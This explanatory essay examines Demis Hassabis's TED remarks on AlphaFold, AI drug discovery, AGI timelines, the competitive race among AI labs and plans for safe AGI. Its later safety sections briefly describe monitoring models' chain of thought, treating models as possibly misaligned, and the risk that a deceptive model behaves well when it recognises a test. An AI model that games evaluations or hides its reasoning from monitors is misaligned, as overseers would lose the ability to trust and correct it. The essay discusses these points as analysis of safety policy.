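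So far, those users' work in medicine has mostly been research that may lead to treatments later. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a case in which scientists wanted to use a syringe-like structure from a bacterium to inject proteins into human cells. No one had determined the shape of its tip experimentally, so they used AlphaFold's prediction to find the part that recognises a target, and swapped it. The altered syringe worked on human and mouse cells.

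### What DeepMind gave away, and what it kept

"We open-sourced AlphaFold and gave everything away," Hassabis told Anderson. This is accurate for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind released the code and a trained model in July 2021, and a year later Google DeepMind (2022) offered all 200 million structures for download. The licence allows commercial use.

The policy changed within weeks of the conversation. In May 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper without the code. Scientists could use the system only through a website, for non-commercial work, with limits on which small molecules they could try. More than 500 people signed a protest letter, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), which said that turning the paper's outline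 of the algorithms into working code would take months. *Nature* replied that it also weighs biosecurity in such cases. DeepMind's stated reasons included protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

DeepMind released the code that November. It gave the trained model only to academics who asked for it. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that the terms prohibited commercial use.

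In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3's successor, a drug design engine called IsoDDE. In the company's own tests, IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules. It also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. Isomorphic has shared far less about this system than about AlphaFold 3. IsoDDE is proprietary, and Callaway (2026) reported that its 27-page technical report gives little insight into how it works.

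Rivals may soon catch up despite the secrecy. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the competing model Boltz-2, told Callaway that he doubted private data had been essential to IsoDDE's results and called them a baseline "to match — but also to pass". In May 2026 the Biohub, a research institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan created, released ESMFold2, which is free for commercial use, with an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. The Biohub says that ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*.

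### From years to months?

Anderson suggested that dramatic medical breakthroughs were coming in the next few years. Hassabis answered that he hoped drug discovery would shrink from years to perhaps months. Discovery is the stage before human trials, when researchers choose a protein to target and design a molecule that acts on it. Even if it became much faster, patients would still face most of the wait for a new drug.

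The American regulator's figures, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), show why:

| Trial phase | Main question | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that only about 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Better molecules might fail less often, which would be worth more than a quicker search, but only trials can show whether they do. Hassabis also hoped for drugs that bind to the right spot and "nothing else in the body", and so have no side effects. Such drugs could still have side effects, because blocking the intended protein can do harm.

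On drug discovery alone, Isomorphic's own account partly supports Hassabis. In a breathless October article, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) relayed a five-year review by the company's president, Max Jaderberg, who said that IsoDDE takes days to search a space of possible molecules that takes conventional methods years. But the search is only one step in discovery, and chemists must still make the molecules and test them in cells and animals. Isomorphic conceded in its IsoDDE announcement that knowing the structures of molecules "was not sufficient" for real drug discovery, a more modest view of AlphaFold than the one Hassabis gave on stage.

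The company's trial dates have slipped. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in human trials by the end of that year. By February 2026, the reported target for the first clinical candidates was late 2026 (Dubach, 2026).

Isomorphic raised $5 billion on 17 November 2026. The company cited positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology and spoke of driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials", but gave no date (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The round followed one of $2.1 billion in May, as Jensen (2026) noted in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*. With a $600 million round in 2025, the total comes to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, reported a cancer research partnership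 with the drug company MSD that came six days after the funding round, when Isomorphic had still not announced a first human trial.

Five years without a drug in trials is not unusual for a young drug company, and Isomorphic spent much of that time building its tools. But the lack of trials means nobody outside the company can yet check the claim about months.

Another company's drug is much further along. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus discovered and Takeda bought, has had positive results in Phase 3 trials, and AIAIAI.FYI expects the American regulator to decide on it in early 2027. The pill could become the first approved drug that is arguably "AI-discovered", though the label is disputed because Nimbus used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning to find it.

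## AGI: when it may come, the race between companies, and building it safely

Hassabis gave no date for AGI on stage. He said only that laboratories should cooperate more "as we get closer to AGI", so his safety plan depends on somebody knowing roughly when AGI is close. He has been more specific about timing on other occasions.

### His forecasts

Two months before TED, Hassabis was a guest on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he avoided committing himself, but implied that AGI-like systems were on track for 2030 and said he wouldn't be surprised to see them within a decade. A 2025 TIME profile put his estimate at five to ten years and called it rather pessimistic by industry standards.

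He gave at least four more forecasts in 2026. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) reported one from a February summit in New Delhi. In the spring he told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to the transcript in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*. In the Stanford conversation, which took place in May and which McDowell published in June, he expected AGI in "20, 30 plus or minus a year", according to the automatic transcript. The "20, 30" is almost certainly an error for 2030. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

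| Date | Forecast | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Within a decade, on track for 2030 | By 2034, perhaps 2030 |
| 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031–2034 |
| Spring 2026 | Very good chance within 5 years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 (published in June) | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

Between 2025 and October 2026, the latest date in Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved six years closer, and the earliest only two. How his forecast changed in between is less clear. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) turned the Stanford remark into "three to five years". In the spring, Hassabis told Stebbings that his view hadn't really changed, because his co-founder Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take about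 twenty years, but by October he was saying that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

"My definition of AGI has never changed," Hassabis said at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, and he was still using almost the same words in July. In February he also said that the systems of the day lacked true creativity, long-term planning, the ability to go on learning, and consistency. A model could win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and still fail at a simple problem if someone worded it differently. He told Stebbings there might be a 50/50 chance that AGI needs some further breakthrough on top of today's models.

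### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911, then seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version with a cutoff of 1901, in which the system has to reproduce Einstein's papers of 1905, including special relativity. The 1911 cutoff would give the system part of the answer, because by then Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and had predicted that gravity bends light.

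The test requires a new theory, which goes beyond the AI proofs of 2026. But it matches his definition poorly, because almost no human could pass it, and a system that passed might still be bad at planning a year's work. It would also be hard to run properly, because much less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, and a single later document left in the training data by mistake could reveal the theory.

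### The Moloch trap

Anderson worried that companies would not wait until AGI was safe. He borrowed the term "Moloch trap" from Liv Boeree, a poker champion who had spoken about it at a TED event the year before. In a Moloch trap, competition drives companies to do things that none of their leaders would choose alone.

A simple game shows how this can happen. Two companies each choose whether to take care or rush. Each cell below gives company A's payoff and then company B's, using numbers invented for illustration.

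| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by taking care. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 2 each when they could have had 3. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or stupid. Good intentions don't help much, because a company that takes care while the other rushes gets the worst result in the table.

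A regulator could change the outcome by fining a company 1.5 points for rushing. Rushing against a careful rival would then yield 2.5 points, compared with 3 for taking care. Against a rival that rushes, it would yield 0.5, compared with 1. Both companies would therefore do better by taking care. The fine would have to be enforced reliably against every competitor. The table also includes only the two companies' payoffs, although the public would bear much of the harm from an accident.

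### Did ChatGPT make Google rush?

Anderson thought the companies were already caught in a race. OpenAI and Microsoft released ChatGPT, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted to make Google dance. Anderson said Google responded by putting Hassabis in charge of its whole AI effort and rushing out products, some of them embarrassing. Anderson also called Meta's release of an open-source model "arguably a reckless act", and asked Hassabis whether all this was terrifying.

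Hassabis replied that Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, and already had many large language models. Its researchers had focused on the models' flaws, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and wanted to fix them before a release. ChatGPT showed that tens of millions of people found such systems useful despite these flaws.

That is a reasonable defence of releasing chatbots, but it doesn't answer Anderson's question about how competition affects companies' decisions. Users can tolerate a chatbot's mistakes because they can usually notice and ignore them. They may not be able to do that with an AGI's mistakes.

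Axios reported that Hassabis acknowledged competitive pressure from ChatGPT had pushed Google to release its tools earlier than it otherwise would have, but he doesn't quite say that in The Singju Post's transcript. The earlier release is a fair inference from his remark that DeepMind would have wanted to improve the models first. Anderson offered competitive pressure as the explanation, while Hassabis talked about having learned something from the public's reaction.

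On stage in 2024, Hassabis thought that what was happening was "probably" OK for the moment. Two years later, at Stanford, he came much closer to Anderson's view. He called the race perhaps the most ferocious competition there has ever been and "pretty life or death" for the companies, and said there was a second race between the United States and China on top of it. He described the situation as a prisoners' dilemma, the standard name for the game in the table. He said that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, even if it had arrived ten years later.

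### The plan for safe architectures

Hassabis expects that there are many ways to build AGI safely and some that are dangerous. He described a bottleneck that humanity has to get through, and his way through it has three steps:

1. **Laboratories cooperate more as AGI gets closer.** This assumes that they can tell when it is close, and that rivals will give up an advantage at the moment when it is worth most. Hassabis took comfort from the fact that most of the scientists know one another and talk at conferences. But scientists don't set their companies' release dates, and few of the friendships are likely to bridge the American–Chinese divide.
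2. **The first AGI systems have safe architectures.** Someone must therefore be able to recognise a safe design before relying on it, and the safe design must be ready before an unsafe one works.
3. **Later systems derive from the safe ones.** He spoke of many kinds of system "sharded off" from the first designs. This works only if safety survives modification, and if nobody builds a powerful system from some other starting point.

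Axios complained that he did not say how the cooperation would work or what process would bring it about. The complaint is fair, because when Anderson asked whether governments should define a level playing field, Hassabis said only that government, civil society and academia all had a critical role.

Other speakers at TED2024 made more concrete proposals. Helen Toner, a researcher who left OpenAI's board after it failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, wanted AI companies to disclose what they are working on and allow outside audits. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics, argued for something like a "right to repair", which would let people find and fix flaws in AI systems. Toner's proposal is directly relevant to the trap, since companies can't keep an agreement to be careful if they can't check on each other. It would not by itself punish a company caught rushing.

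### What a mathematical guarantee would take

Hassabis wanted the first AGI systems to come with mathematical guarantees, "or at least some practical guarantees", about what they do. A month after the conversation, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out three parts that mathematical guarantees would require. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

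In an invented example, an AI controls a patient's drug pump. The world model is a rule for the drug's level in the blood. Each hour, the body clears 20% of the drug there, and the pump adds a dose d.

next level = 0.8 × current level + d

Under the specification, the level must never exceed 10. Suppose the designers prevent the AI from giving a dose above 2. If the level is at most 10 now, then in an hour it is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. The same calculation applies to every later hour, so a patient who starts at or below 10 never goes above it. This guarantee holds whatever the AI's reasons for choosing a dose.

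Suppose one patient's weak kidneys clear only 10% an hour. From a level of 10, a dose of 2 gives 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11, which exceeds the limit. This happens because the proof, though valid, relies on a world model that is wrong about this patient.

Andrew Dickson made this objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and a strong guarantee about the physical world needs models and measurements far more exact than anyone has for, say, human biology. The specification is also difficult, because nobody knows how to write "does no serious harm" as a formula. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that guarantees come in degrees. Their approach allows world models that include uncertainty and proofs that harm is improbable rather than impossible, and they expect AI to help write the models.

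The critics have the stronger argument about general systems. AI has become very good at writing checkable proofs, so the verifier now looks like the easiest of the three parts. But an AGI that can do anything a person can would need a world model covering everything a person can affect. Guarantees are much more plausible for narrow systems, such as pump controllers or security software.

### DeepMind's practical measures

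Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sorts the risks into four kinds: misuse by people; misalignment, in which an AI knowingly acts against its developers' intentions; honest mistakes; and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many parties, with no single one at fault.

They propose two defences against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model to pursue the right goals, partly by using AI to help people judge work too complex for them to judge alone. They then treat the model as if this training had failed, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. One way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan write on the DeepMind Institute's website that developers must try to preserve this view of the model's reasoning.

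This is more realistic than waiting for a proof, but it gives up the certainty that a safe architecture seemed to offer. Shah and colleagues also concentrate on misuse and misalignment and set aside structural risks, which include the Moloch trap.

The company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published a month after the TED conversation, turns some of these ideas into commitments. It defines critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model without safeguards could do severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Under the third version, from September 2025, a model that reaches a relevant threshold needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it is released publicly. In the second version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers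 adopted similar ones, which follows the logic of the payoff table.

### AI that improves AI

Anderson's most specific fear was that a company with $100 billion at stake would fall behind and let its AI rewrite its own code to try to catch up "in nine hours over the weekend". The nine hours came from AlphaZero's chess training. Hassabis answered, "we must avoid that, of course, clearly", and then talked about cooperation.

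A slower version of this is now under way. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* records that, two months before TED, Hassabis agreed that AGI could speed up AI research. In spring 2026, in an interview that Versolexis transcribed, he told Stebbings that coding and mathematics tools were helping the leading laboratories build their next models. He gave this as one reason those laboratories were pulling away from the rest.

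Companies face the same competitive pressure to use AI tools that help researchers, even though such tools are far from an AI that rewrites itself over a weekend. A laboratory that refused to use them would fall behind those that did. AI could therefore take over more and more of its own development without any company making the desperate choice that Anderson imagined.

### A testing body for frontier models

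In July 2026 Hassabis proposed the mechanism that Axios had found missing, a standards body led by the United States, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is private and funded by the industry, but a government agency oversees it.

The new body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". Their developers would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market, wherever it came from and whether or not its code was open. Smaller models would be exempt. If the danger became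 serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. A month earlier, the American government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". His proposal also gave the United States a larger role than the one he had made in the spring, when he told Stebbings that there should be an international body similar to the atomic energy agency.

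Compulsory tests would work like the fine in the payoff table, because a company could no longer gain much by rushing a model that then failed. Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but a pass doesn't prove that its architecture is safe, because testers can miss problems and a deceptive model might behave well when it recognises the test. A review before release also comes too late to control a model that is already speeding up research inside the company. Only the proposed power to coordinate a slowdown would help with that, and Hassabis did not explain who could invoke it or what would happen to a laboratory that refused.

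### "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation"

Three months after the essay, Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation." According to 澎湃新闻, he argued that lawmakers who rush to regulate a technology before people understand it will almost certainly get it wrong. Kanchwala thought this was in tension with Hassabis's warning in Dublin a week earlier that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards.

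The two positions are consistent if he objects specifically to detailed law that is slow to change. He had said at Stanford that a rule written two years earlier would almost certainly already be wrong, and that regulation had to be "fleet-footed". The body he proposed would revise its tests perhaps every quarter, and the tests would become mandatory only after they had been shown to work.

They fit less well on when to act. In July Hassabis wrote that progress was outpacing understanding and that action was urgent. If understanding keeps falling behind, a government that waits for it to catch up will never regulate. Hassabis also forecasts AGI in 2028 or 2029, which makes waiting harder to defend. The voluntary stage would have at most two or three years to produce tests good enough to make compulsory, and until they were compulsory, a company could still gain by skipping them.
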